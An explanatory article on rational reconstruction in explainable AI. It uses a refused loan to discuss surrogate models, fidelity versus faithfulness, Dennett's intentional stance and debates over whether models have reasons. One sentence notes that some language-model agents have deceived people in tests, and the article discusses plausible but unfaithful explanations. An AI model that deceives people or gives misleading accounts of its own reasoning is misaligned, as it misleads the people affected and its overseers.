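# Rational reconstruction of AI decisions: explaining a model's output through an imagined rational agent

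## What it means to explain a decision through an imagined agent

A rational reconstruction of an AI system's decision explains the decision as the conclusion an imagined rational agent would reach from stated beliefs, goals and reasons. A person or a second program examines the system's input and output and writes a line of reasoning that connects them. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people, and takes its name from an older practice in philosophy.

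Suppose a lender's machine-learning model refuses a loan application, and the applicant asks why. An employee, who cannot see inside the model either, looks over the file and answers that a careful loan officer would have refused too, because the applicant's debts were too high for their income. That loan officer is the imagined agent. The officer's goal is to lend only to people who will repay. The officer also believes that the applicant's debts are high for their income and that people in that position often fail to repay, and so would refuse the loan.

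Taken literally, the answer gives the applicant very little information about the model, only that a sensible person could have reached the same refusal. The model may have weighed debts against income or used the applicant's postcode. The employee's sentence would be true either way, since it is about loan officers. Most applicants would still take it as the model's reason and act on it, perhaps by paying off a debt before applying again, which would achieve nothing if the model had used their postcode.

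### The terms, applied to the loan

The lender's model is a black box. An observer can see its outputs, but its workings are secret or too complex to follow. The employee's answer is a post hoc explanation, which means it is given afterward and does not come from the process that made the decision. Many such explanations do not depend on the kind of model being explained, and Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, remarks that they do not even try to open the black box. The term "post hoc explanation" resembles "post hoc rationalization", a palatable story that covers up the true one, but Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* points out that the similar name is not evidence against the practice.

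Often the explanation rests on a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box and explained in its place. *Fairwashing* (2019) distinguishes explaining a whole model from explaining a single outcome. Let *b* be the black-box model and *X* a set of loan applications. Explaining the whole model means using *b* and *X* to derive one interpretable predictor, such as a decision tree, that approximates *b* across *X*. Explaining the outcome for one application *x* means using *b* and *x* to derive a predictor that approximates *b* only near *x*. The widely used tool LIME does this with a linear model. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) adds a step, in which a procedure ε derives the explanation *e* = ε(*c*, *x*) from the surrogate *c* and the case *x*. If *c* is a decision tree, *e* might be the branch that the application follows, ending in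 "debts high for income, therefore refuse".

Fidelity measures how well the imitation works. It is the share of cases in which the surrogate, or a reconstruction, gives the same output as the model:

fidelity = (number of applications *x* in *X* with *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) / (number of applications in *X*)

A rule with high fidelity matches the model's outputs, but the model may produce them in a different way. For example, the debt rule and the lender's model could agree on every application in the files even though the model uses postcodes, if the heavily indebted applicants all happen to live in the same few districts.

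An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what inside the model produced the output. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli reserves the phrase "real explanations" for those that are faithful to how a system computes its predictions. An explanation is plausible when readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The employee's answer is highly plausible because everyone knows that lenders worry about debt, but nobody in the story has checked whether it is faithful.

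The last pair of terms comes from the philosophy of action. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not the decider relied on it. A motivating reason is a consideration the decider did rely on, whether or not it was true or good. High debts are a normative reason to refuse a loan. A human officer who ignored the debts and refused out of dislike for the applicant's neighbourhood had a bad motivating reason. An officer who misread the file and refused because of debts that did not exist had a false motivating reason.

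*Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them* (Baum, Köhl and Schmidt, 2017) gives the example of a bank's automated hiring system that ranks a young black woman last. An explanation that cites her lack of work experience would make the ranking look permissible. If the system ranked her last because of a bias against people of colour, that explanation cites something causally irrelevant, and receiving it gives her grounds to trust the system less. Baum and colleagues think an accurate admission of the bias would damage trust less than the misleading explanation. One can ask whether the cited reason made any difference to the output without settling the separate dispute over whether a model can have motivating reasons at all.

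### Where the idea comes from

Rudolf Carnap used the phrase "rational reconstruction" (*rationale Nachkonstruktion*) in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* in 1928, and Beaney (2013), in *Analytic Philosophy and History of Philosophy*, knows of no earlier use of it for a philosophical method. The distinction behind the phrase goes back to Kant, who separated questions of fact from questions of entitlement. Later German philosophers separated the genesis of a belief (how someone came to hold it) from its validity.

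Carnap wanted to show how to define all the concepts of science, step by step, from a few basic ones. People do not acquire concepts that way. One of his examples is a botanist who recognises a plant's species at a glance. For scientific purposes, someone must also write down the characteristics that mark the species. These must lead to the same identification, but they need not describe how the botanist actually reached it. Carnap later called the aim "a schematized description of an imaginary procedure, consisting of rationally prescribed steps", with essentially the same results as the real psychological process. The botanist resembles the lender's model in that an observer gets a quick verdict and no reasoning.

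Carnap did not think there was one correct reconstruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses that the book allows many systems, some starting from a person's experiences and others from physical particles, each with advantages for some purpose. That tolerance suits someone designing a language for science better than someone who wants to know why a lender refused a particular loan. Several incompatible sets of reasons may fit the lender's decisions, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

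Hans Reichenbach gave the idea its best-known formulation. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that real thinking is vague, skips steps and seldom follows strict logic. The theory of knowledge should therefore construct a justifiable series of steps from the starting point of a thought to its result, "replacing the real intermediate links". On this view, it is never a valid objection that actual thinking does not conform to the construction, although a "postulate of correspondence" still ties the two together. Similarly, the steps in a mathematician's published proof are seldom the ones by which the mathematician found the theorem. Reichenbach called the process of finding a result the context of discovery and the presentation of its justification the context of justification.

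A valid proof establishes its theorem however the mathematician found it, so readers don't need to know its history. A loan refusal is different because how the model reached it matters to the applicant. If the model relied on postcode, the applicant could still complain that the lender had treated them unfairly, even if there were a good argument for refusal.

W. V. Quine made a related objection to Carnap in 1968. Carnap had originally hoped to translate science strictly into the language of logic and experience, but later settled for less. Quine argued that without the strict translation, it is better to find out how people in fact develop and learn science than "to fabricate a fictitious structure to a similar effect". Alan Richardson's essay *Rational Reconstruction* suggests that Carnap's later work contains a sort of reply: reconstruction is meant to supply clearer concepts for future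 use, not to establish facts about the past. A lender drafting next year's lending policy could use the careful loan officer in this way. But an applicant who disputes last week's refusal is asking about the past, so Quine's objection applies fully to that case.

Imre Lakatos extended the method from concepts to historical events. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970), he argued that historians need a theory of what makes science rational. They use it to write an "internal history" that explains the growth of knowledge rationally, and must supplement this with an "external history" of psychological and social causes. He proposed telling the internal history in the text and indicating in footnotes how the actual history "misbehaved", as one way to mark the discrepancies. For example, the chemist William Prout held that all atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's.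 Lakatos portrayed him as knowing that chlorine's was 35.5 and keeping the theory anyway, but mentioned in a footnote that Prout actually believed it was 36.

The historian Thomas Kuhn protested that this was "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples". Lakatos later called the footnote proposal an unsuccessful joke. Schindler, who tells the story in *Beyond footnotes*, considers the distortion of Prout minor but the general recipe unacceptable, and insists that one can reconstruct the logic of a decision without falsifying the record. The Prout case is relevant to explaining AI systems because the reconstruction attributed to a real thinker a belief he never had. A chapter on philosophical method, *rational reconstructions*, recommends that authors be explicit about what rationality they have imported. In the loan case, the debts and the income came from the file, while the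 employee added the officer's carefulness, the goal of repayment and the belief that links debt to default.

Schindler also finds in Lakatos a sensible way to compare rival reconstructions, which is to prefer the theory that makes rational sense of more of the historical facts. This criterion closely resembles fidelity and has a similar weakness, because a set of reasons can account for every recorded decision and still be wrong about what produced them.

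Jürgen Habermas used the same phrase for the more ambitious task of making explicit the rules that competent speakers follow but cannot state, such as those of their grammar. As in Carnap's and Reichenbach's work, the reconstruction does not describe anyone's actual train of thought. But Habermas holds that speakers really have mastered the rules, so a reconstruction is a hypothesis about the speakers and can be false even if it yields the right sentences. In the loan case, the corresponding claim would be that the model had in some sense learned the debt rule, and the employee has no evidence for that.

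For all four philosophers, a reconstruction states how someone could reason to a result, and need not report how anyone reached it. They differ on how much besides the result has to match.

The same step appeared in computing well before modern machine learning. Early expert systems drew conclusions from rules that specialists had supplied, and their explanations were little more than logs of the rules applied. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that such logs suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it, and that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning substantially and add information. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built a tool on that principle to explain factory plans for machining parts. The tool assembled lines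 of reasoning that could justify whatever part of the plan the user questioned, without using the planning program's log.

### What the method is not

A rational reconstruction differs from a list of the input features that mattered, though people easily confuse the two. *What made you do this?* (2018) defines such a list exactly as a "sufficient input subset". Let *f*(*x*) be the model's estimate that an applicant will default, and suppose the lender refuses whenever *f*(*x*) is at least some threshold τ. If the debts and income alone keep the estimate at or above τ, with no information about anything else in the application, then those two entries suffice for the refusal. Unlike the employee's answer, this is a finding about the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But the list, which could just as easily include a postcode, contains no goal and does not explain why high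 debts should count against a loan.

Tracing the computation gives a different kind of explanation. For a simple sorting program, the trace is a series of comparisons between numbers, which a reader can follow. For a neural network, it is a record of every artificial neuron and every signal that passed between them, which almost no one can read. Baum and colleagues grant that such a record may be a true causal explanation, but they call it beside the point for an applicant who wants to know whether a decision was fair. The employee's answer is readable, but unlike the trace, it may not be faithful to how the decision was made.

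A model can also generate an explanation of its own output, called a self-report. Suppose the lender's model is a language model that generates a sentence about excessive debt under each refusal. This sentence is a rationale, a statement in ordinary language of reasons for an output. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) proposes the name "Rational AI" for methods that enable a black-box system to produce rationales for its own outputs, and warns readers not to confuse this with the rational agent of AI textbooks. A self-report differs from a reconstruction because it comes from the system being explained, though its wording may be identical to the employee's. That source does not make it faithful, so it needs the same checks as a reconstruction.

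The field's terms do not reliably distinguish explanations that match the model from those that are only sensible stories, so readers have to check which kind a paper means. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, introduced "AI rationalization" for explanations of a system's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They trained a network on the remarks of people playing the arcade game *Frogger* so that it could put a game-playing program's moves into words. They state that the result need not reflect the program's true decision process, though it must give some insight into what the program is doing. For Baum and colleagues, a "rationalizing explanation" is accurate only if it cites the goals and information that actually led to the output, and a trustworthy system has to give accurate ones. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*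 uses "reason explanations" for those that cite the decider's motivating reasons, and *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* denies that current methods supply any. The subtitle of *Fairwashing* describes "rationalization" as a risk.

The refused applicant could ask the employee three questions. How did you arrive at these reasons, when others would also have fit the refusal? What do they show about the model or the merits of the decision? Could they mislead me about why I was refused or what I should change? These questions apply to every rational reconstruction of an AI decision, and the answers depend on how its author built it and what the author checked.

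## Treating the system as a rational agent, and whether it has reasons

The employee who explained a loan refusal by imagining a careful loan officer was using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett introduced the idea in 1971, and philosophers still disagree about what the success of such predictions shows. In the lender's case, they disagree about whether "it refused because of the debts" can ever describe the model, or only the imagined officer.

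### The three stances

Dennett set the intentional stance beside two other ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of. For a chess computer, this would mean calculating how electrons flow after someone presses a key. From the design stance, the observer relies on what the parts are for. Someone could predict how a chainsaw will behave from a diagram of its moving parts, and a programmer could predict the chess computer's move by following millions of lines of code. From the intentional stance, the observer simply supposes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position.

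Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) breaks the strategy into steps. The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. The observer then does the same for its desires, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires given those beliefs. The observer assigns the beliefs without looking inside the thing for them.

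In Zerilli's chess example, the observer attributes to the computer a desire to win and beliefs drawn from the rules and the board, including which 20 or 30 moves are legal. The observer then ranks the moves from wisest to most foolish and expects the computer to play one of the top four. This gives a useful forecast for very little work, but the observer has to play chess well enough to rank the moves. The method also fails wherever the computer falls short of rationality. The observer can't predict a programming error by asking what a good player would do, so Dennett had the observer return to the design stance for faults. The same problem arises with a lending model that has picked up an accidental pattern in its training data.

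### From the decision back to the beliefs

An explanation runs these steps in reverse. The explainer already knows the decision and has to find beliefs and desires that would lead to it. Zerilli expresses the relation with a pair of functions. Prediction computes

*f*(objective, environment) = policy

where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Explanation computes the inverse:

*f*⁻¹(policy) = (objective, environment)

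Many combinations of goals and beliefs produce the same policy, so *f*⁻¹ returns a set of them, not the single answer the notation suggests. For example, one loan officer wants to avoid losses and believes that heavily indebted people default. Another wants a promotion and believes that the branch manager dislikes lending to heavily indebted people. Both refuse the same applicants. An employee who has to explain one refusal knows the policy's output for only that case, so even more combinations fit.

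The philosopher Donald Davidson used a principle of charity to explain how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. What people say depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's interpreter therefore assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and looks for meanings that fit this assumption. In one of his examples, a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl". The friend probably uses the word differently and is not mistaken about the boat. Davidson considered charity unavoidable, because without it an interpreter would have no basis for attributing any beliefs to the speaker.

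An employee who interprets the lender's model charitably will attribute the refusal to the applicant's debts rather than the postcode, since a sensible lender has good reason to care about debts. An applicant who suspects discrimination would want the employee to favour the postcode explanation, or neither. An interpreter can keep questioning a human speaker until the answers contradict a charitable reading. The employee has only one refusal to interpret and can't test the reading this way, so charity will tend to make the model look better than it is.

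### Zerilli's argument for explaining at this level

Zerilli thinks that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified, even if it leaves out or idealises the computation. The argument starts from how people judge one another. If a council bans tall buildings, it is far more useful to hear that the majority thought the ban necessary to protect local recreation areas than to see scans of the councillors' brains from before the vote. Courts and companies explain their decisions in the same terms.

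Zerilli then adds the premise that a machine doing a job a person used to do should face the same standard the person faced, unless something outweighs equal treatment. Zerilli also relies here on the claim that a human brain is at least as hard to follow as a neural network. The loan case suggests an exception to the premise. An institution can rerun its model on an altered application as often as it likes, which it can't do with a loan officer's mind, so it could reasonably owe the applicant more when it uses the model.

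In the next premises, Zerilli gives two reasons why such explanations are good, besides people being used to them. They are short enough for the person affected to understand, and they allow predictions, which Zerilli uses to verify them. To know why someone acted, one must know that the stated factors were really operative, which for Zerilli means that one could reliably predict the same outcome from them if events were replayed. Neither property would be enough alone. For example, a perfect simulation of the lender's model would predict every decision without helping the applicant understand why the model made it.

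Zerilli asks that the predictions be at least as accurate as people are when they explain their own decisions, but concedes that it may be impossible to measure how accurate people are, so the standard has no numerical threshold. Zerilli also assumes that the systems in question, which learn from labelled examples to score or classify, are too simple to have deceptive motives. This assumption is reasonable for a model that scores loan applications, but not for language models that act as agents, some of which have deceived people in tests.

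The last premise is that machine-learning systems have something that can play the part of beliefs and desires. Zerilli's example is a neural network that sorts prisoners into high and low risk of reoffending. It takes 80 input variables and passes them through three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 artificial neurons. The inputs are its beliefs about the prisoner. The generalisations it learned in training are its standing beliefs, which Zerilli imagines, very crudely, as rules such as these:

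- if the offence is more serious than *m* and the prisoner is older than *b*, high risk; otherwise low
- if the prisoner has more than *n* recorded episodes, high risk; otherwise low
- if the prisoner behaved well, low risk; otherwise high

With *m* = 8 on a ten-point scale and *b* = 21, anyone can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will be rated low risk, because all three rules give that result. For a well-behaved 40-year-old with an offence of seriousness 9, the first rule gives high risk and the third gives low, so an observer would also need to know which rule takes precedence.

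Zerilli argues that even a sparse set of beliefs can predict a great deal, and cites Dressel and Farid's 2018 study of a risk tool that uses 137 variables. Zerilli takes the study to show that age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the tool's scores, but it found that a rule using those two variables predicts reoffending about as accurately as the tool does. Equal accuracy does not show that the rule reproduces the tool's scores, because two rules that each classify 65% of people correctly could disagree about as many as 70% of them.

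Attributing desires to the system is harder to defend, as Zerilli admits. We can say that a chess program aims to win and that a thermostat aims to keep a room at a set temperature. But the risk network only gives the kind of answer its developers trained it to give, so its goal seems to amount to doing what it does. Zerilli replies that a trivial goal can still matter to a prediction. Suppose a parole officer believes that certain traits go with reoffending. An observer can't use that belief to predict the officer's next decision unless the officer also aims to judge risk accurately. An officer with a secret tie to the prisoner might ignore the belief. The network has no ulterior motive, so an observer can safely assume its goal, which adds little to the prediction.

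A stronger objection to the test of replaying events comes from Zerilli's example of a risk model that uses criminal history and age but has no information about race. Because race correlates with both in most data, an explanation that cited race might predict the scores well. Zerilli calls such an explanation "in some measure misleading", though valuable for drawing attention to the correlation. It would pass the test, at least while the correlation held, even though race was not an operative factor. An explanation must therefore still predict the model's outputs when someone separates factors that normally go together.

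Zerilli accepts that a belief-desire explanation is not always enough. Some systems find correlations that nobody can interpret. One model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, and the likely cause was that doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the model "believed" asthma to be protective could not tell whether to trust its advice. Repairing a malfunction also requires the design stance. Zerilli also allows that an explanation that does not mention beliefs would serve if it were equally short and predictive. The imagined agent is therefore a convenience, and a rule that reads "debts above 40% of income, therefore refuse" might explain the decision equally well without an imagined officer.

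### Pattern, fiction or character

People who find the imagined agent useful still disagree about what it is. The most demanding view is that its beliefs are real states inside the system, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held about human beliefs. In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers look inside AI systems for their goals and models of the world, and record these as propositions. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) offers a first step by applying a formal theory of reasons to neural networks, and quotes Chalmers's warning that "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques". The employee cannot look inside the system, and so needs an account that does not depend on identifying its internal states.

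Dennett's own answer was that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour. In an article of 1991, he counted a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item. Suppose the lender's files contain 10,000 decisions. Recording each as a refusal or an approval takes 10,000 bits. If the debt rule gets all but 100 of them right, the record needs only the rule and a list of the exceptions, and picking out 100 cases from 10,000 takes about

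log₂ C(10,000, 100) ≈ 800 bits

The debt rule therefore captures a real pattern in the decisions. But a postcode rule might shorten the record just as much, and Dennett accepted that two quite different sets of beliefs could describe the same individual equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. An applicant need not accept this yet, because the lender can test which pattern continues. The two rules agree on the existing files but give different answers for an application with high debts and a favourable postcode. Researchers can also test formally whether describing a system as an agent predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism.

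A fictionalist claims less than Dennett. Fictionalists in philosophy talk about some kind of thing, such as possible worlds, without believing that it exists. They put an operator *F*, "according to the fiction", in front of their statements. The statement

*F*(the officer thought the debts too high)

can be true although there is no officer, and it does not entail the statement inside the brackets. Fisher (2025), in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, extends this to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with a high degree of autonomy. On Fisher's view such agents do not really exist as bearers of intentions or responsibility. Their developers tell a story in which they do, and the story can be useful in the way that a children's game is when the floor becomes lava and the players really jump from cushion to cushion.

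Fisher is concerned with responsibility. If a psychiatrist and a patient both treat an AI adviser as an oracle and it recommends the wrong drug, it may be unclear who should answer for the harm. If everyone understands from the start that the adviser is a fictional provider of care, the psychiatrist and the health system can take responsibility for what it recommends. Fisher does not discuss how to explain a particular output, but one of his comparisons helps. He thinks AI agents are closer to historical dramas, which invent scenes and characters to portray something true, than to most novels, which describe events that never happened.

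The loan officer is like a historical drama, since the employee invented the officer around real figures. But a historical drama can get the history wrong, and a viewer cannot discover this from the drama alone. The lender also writes the officer's explanation and benefits if the officer seems prudent. Fisher wants developers to make the pretence explicit. Otherwise, an applicant who reads in the refusal letter that "the debts were too high" cannot tell that an *F* belongs in front of the sentence.

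With a language model, the imagined agent may be a character that the model simulates. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained on the writing of many people, who contradict one another, has no single set of beliefs of its own, but can infer from the start of a document what the writer probably believes and wants, and continue accordingly. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), described chatbots as playing characters. They used the example of twenty questions, with the chatbot as the player who thinks of an object for the other to guess. If the chatbot reveals its object at the end and the user has it regenerate that answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, whereas a human player would have had one object in mind throughout.

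A developer may have instructed a language model to act as a cautious loan officer, and Fisher notes that developers routinely give AI agents a persona, goals and limits. A reconstruction of the model's decision then describes a character that the developer asked for, and it is false if the model was playing a different one. Even if the character is right, the game of twenty questions suggests that the model may not have settled on a particular reason until it generated text stating one. An ordinary scoring model doesn't simulate anyone, so in its case the officer can only be a pattern or a fiction.

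### Reasons as information with a role

Whether the model itself can have motivating reasons, as the human officer does, depends first on whether anything in it has content. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of meaning, puts it, "Without content, there are no reasons." For the debts to be the model's reason, something in the model has to be about debts. The number in the debt column is about debts for the clerk who typed it in, but that doesn't settle whether it is about anything for the model. The book also warns that if a system's verdicts match the right ones only by coincidence, nobody has grounds to rely on it in new cases.

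*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* makes it easier for a model to count as having reasons. A motivating reason is usually defined as something the agent takes to count in favour of an act. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith remove any requirement of awareness and define it as a piece of information that plays a certain role in determining the output. If the lender's model refuses because the file lists high debts, the high debts are its motivating reason. The model also reasons, in a thin sense, as long as it is disposed to reach certain conclusions from certain premises.

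The "certain role" involves more than influence on the result, as one example shows. A personnel manager named Herbert and a hiring system both know that an applicant, April, studied at Yale and that her mother bribed the university to admit her. For the system, the bribe cancels the value of the Yale degree and also counts against April as a sign of poor character. Herbert agrees that it cancels the degree's value, but he likes the bribe because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he cannot tell whether the bribe counted against her, cancelled a point in her favour, or did both.

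A small formula shows the difference. Let *Y* be 1 if April studied at Yale and 0 otherwise, *B* be 1 if there was a bribe and 0 otherwise, and *a* and *b* be positive weights. The system recommends April if her score is high enough.

| What the bribe does | Score |
|---|---|
| Counts against her | *aY* − *bB* |
| Cancels the degree | *aY*(1 − *B*) |
| Does both | *aY*(1 − *B*) − *bB* |

With suitable weights, all three formulas recommend April without the bribe and reject her with it. Herbert could tell them apart by first deleting only Yale from the file. Her score falls by *a* if the bribe only counted against her, and stays the same if the bribe cancelled the degree. He could then delete the bribe too. If the score rises, the bribe also counted against her. Claims about a reason's role can therefore be tested, at least by someone who can see the scores and change the file.

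The paper acknowledges several obstacles. A system may have learned its task without anything that could be called a decision process. If it does have one, the process may be spread across thousands of artificial neurons or use concepts that no human can grasp. The paper proposes giving an approximate account, since people's accounts of their own reasons also simplify far more complicated processes. Where a system has no reasoning process, one can still interpret its systematic behaviour from outside. In practice, one could fit a surrogate model whose reasons are easy to identify.

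That remedy fits badly with the paper's requirement that a reason explanation cite information that actually contributed to the output and avoid confabulations. A surrogate can have high fidelity and still rely on different information from the model, so it also has to match the model on altered files, such as the ones Herbert would need.

### Graff's objection

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, the philosopher Joris Graff rejects the whole approach and names Zerilli and Baum et al. as its defenders. Graff sorts theories of motivating reasons into two families and argues that black-box models cannot have such reasons under either.

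One family of theories explains reasons through causes or dispositions. Davidson gave the classic argument for it in 1963. Suppose an officer knows that an applicant has high debts and has forgotten to sign the form. Either would be a reason to refuse, and the officer may act on only one of them. On Davidson's view, the officer acted on the reason that caused the refusal. But a cause is a reason only if the officer also takes it as counting in favour of refusing, which philosophers call a normative attitude. Graff finds it unclear how any causal or dispositional state of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude.

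A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold. Dennett was willing to treat thermostats as intentional systems, but few people would say that a thermostat regards the cold as a point in favour of heating. The Yale formula is only slightly more complicated. It distinguishes a fact that counts against April from one that cancels a point in her favour, but a spreadsheet can compute it. Defenders of the functional notion can accept that spreadsheets have reasons too, since they don't require awareness. But then "the debts were the model's reason" means only that the debts figure changed the score in a particular way, and most applicants will take it to mean more.

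One reply takes the normative attitude seriously. In an essay on the philosopher Robert Brandom, Marchettoni suggests that statements about normative attitudes can be translated into statements about dispositions, in a language without normative terms. If so, treating something as a reason just is having the right dispositions, and it is no mystery how dispositions ground the attitude. For example, a loan officer who treats high debts as a reason to refuse a loan will object when a colleague ignores them, and will reconsider a refusal on learning that the debt figure was wrong.

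The reply weakens Graff's general point but does not work for the scoring model, which has too few of the relevant dispositions. That model will give a new score if someone corrects the figure, but it never objects to anything and cannot detect that it has treated two similar applicants differently. A language model has many more of these dispositions, since it can criticise another decision or withdraw its own when a user points out an inconsistency. Graff's first argument may therefore succeed for some kinds of system but not others, a difference that a single verdict on all black-box models obscures.

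On interpretative theories, the other family, a reason explanation makes a decision intelligible by showing it in a positive light from the decider's own perspective. Graff draws two requirements from these theories. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further normative why-questions about the decider, and the decider must have concerns and beliefs that people can recognise. In Graff's view, black-box models and the methods for explaining them satisfy neither requirement.

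The loan example supports this. The employee can easily explain that high debts count against an applicant because people with high debts often default, and that default matters because the lender loses money. But these answers describe a loan officer's reasons. Training adjusted the model's numbers until they reproduced past outcomes, and nothing suggests that the model has any concern about losses. Zerilli's example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background is similar. Zerilli reads the classifier as believing that snow indicates a wolf. One can add that snow was good evidence of wolves in its training pictures, which shows the verdict in a mildly positive light, but the explanation can go no further because there is nothing the classifier wants the verdict for.

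In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that explanations in terms of a system's practical reasons can sometimes be fitting. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them. The 2022 paper that Schmidt and Baum wrote with Mantel and Speith suggests how such a premise could help. A system that works well responds, across a broad range of situations, to facts that really favour its recommendations, so its success is not just luck. It would be odd to describe this responsiveness without mentioning reasons.

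Success of this kind shows that the system tracks normative reasons. It is weaker evidence that the system has concerns of its own, because the lender trained the model to serve the lender's concerns. When the employee says that default matters because of the losses, the employee is accurately describing what matters to the lender. An interpretative explanation might then suit the lender's decision to use the model, while the model's contribution still needs a causal one. The argument also helps least in disputed cases, because an applicant who contests a refusal suspects that the system did not work well this time.

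Marchettoni's argument in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (2025) relies on Brandom's account of reasons as moves in a social game, and does not depend on success. A person who makes a claim becomes committed to defending it if someone asks why, and lets others use it as a premise in their own reasoning. If two of the person's claims conflict, they must give one up. Marchettoni argues that an AI system can count as a rational agent if it can play this game, and that the complexity of a neural network does not rule this out. This bears on Graff's requirement about why-questions, since a system that plays the game answers them itself.

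The lender's scoring model clearly cannot take part in giving and asking for reasons, even if an employee answers on its behalf. A human officer who cites high debts comes under pressure to refuse the next heavily indebted applicant too, or to explain the difference. The employee's answer puts no such pressure on the model, which will go on scoring as before. A language model can at least offer reasons and reply to challenges. *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* objects that current language models only conform to regularities that resemble rules and do not respond to the norms behind them. The objection needs a way to distinguish conforming from responding, and behaviour offers a partial one. If a language model says that only the debts mattered, but changes its verdict when someone alters the postcode, it has not kept the commitment that its answer created.

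Graff's (2026) dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, sets a still stricter condition for having moral reasons. Drawing on Wittgenstein, it concludes that AI systems, now and in the foreseeable future, have no moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life". Skilled conversation alone would not meet that condition, so Graff and Marchettoni disagree about what having a reason requires, and better systems will not settle the disagreement. Graff nevertheless thinks that systems that respond to morally important features may be feasible in limited domains. The dissertation develops a formal model of moral reasoning with numerical weights for that purpose, so Graff evidently thinks a program can represent reasons without having any.

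Graff recommends treating the outputs of explainable AI as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises a related problem: the explanations that people affected by automated decisions have most cause to want include reasons, which may be impossible to get from such systems. A rational reconstruction can avoid Graff's objection if its author attributes the reasons to the careful officer. "The model refused because of the debts" is a claim about the model, and if it is read causally, the lender can check it by changing the debts and rerunning the application.

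## Generating candidate reasons and matching them to the system

The lender can test whether an applicant's debts affected the decision only after someone has thought of them as a possible reason. In 2017, Baum and colleagues sketched, but did not build, a mechanism in which one component generates possible reasons, another records what happened inside the system, and a third checks which of those reasons fit the record. Other researchers have since written programs that do much of the generating and some of the matching, but extracting reasons from the record has proved much harder.

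### The three components

For Baum and colleagues, an explanation is a pair

*E* = ⟨*G*, Λ⟩

where *G* is a set of goals and Λ is the information the system used to work out how to achieve them. For the careful loan officer, *G* is repayment, and Λ is the figures in the file plus the belief that links debt to default.

The explanation may use only concepts that its recipient can grasp. Suppose a hiring system has discovered a property that makes someone the perfect employee, but people have no concept for it. The paper calls this property "blagh". "The top applicant has blagh" might be an exactly correct account of the ranking, but the other applicants would learn nothing from it.

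The Confabulator is the component that invents reasons. It needs only a series of inputs and outputs to propose goals and information that would make the outputs sensible. Its proposals are accurate only by luck. A Confabulator can be a group of human experts, a separate program or a part of the system itself, so the employee who came up with the loan officer was acting as one.

The paper's worked example is a program that sorts whole numbers. Given [3, 5, 0], it returns [0, 3, 5]. A Confabulator might attribute to it the goal *S*, that the output contain the same numbers as the input and that none be smaller than the one before it. Two candidate explanations are then

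*E*₁ = ⟨*S*, {0 < 3, 3 < 5}⟩

*E*₂ = ⟨*S*, {0 < 3, 5 > 3}⟩

The candidate reasons state the same facts about the numbers but attribute different comparisons to the program. The output does not show which comparisons the program made, if any, and few users would care.

It would matter if the Confabulator got the goal wrong, which could happen when the records fit more than one goal. Suppose every list on record is in descending order, such as [5, 3, 0]. A program that sorts lists in ascending order returns [0, 3, 5], and so does a program that reverses them. Any number of such records will fit both goals. One list in a different order is enough to separate them, because reversing [3, 5, 0] gives [0, 5, 3], while sorting it gives [0, 3, 5].

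Nobody can specify "choose the best applicant" exactly, as they could a sorting task, so developers train a system on examples and hope that it learns a suitable standard for a good applicant. The Confabulator therefore has to guess the goal as well as the information.

The Extractor records what actually led to the output. For a neural network, this could be the full trace of neurons and signals, which is accurate but unreadable. The Matchmaker then compares the trace with the Confabulator's proposals and selects a "Best Explanation" that satisfies two rules:

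- **Preservation of (im)permissibility:** the Best Explanation is permissible if and only if the actual explanation is. An explanation is permissible if the decision, explained in that way, violates no moral requirement and no practical requirement that comes from the system's purpose.
- **Explanatory equivalence:** if the actual explanation can explain an output for a given input, the Best Explanation can explain it too.

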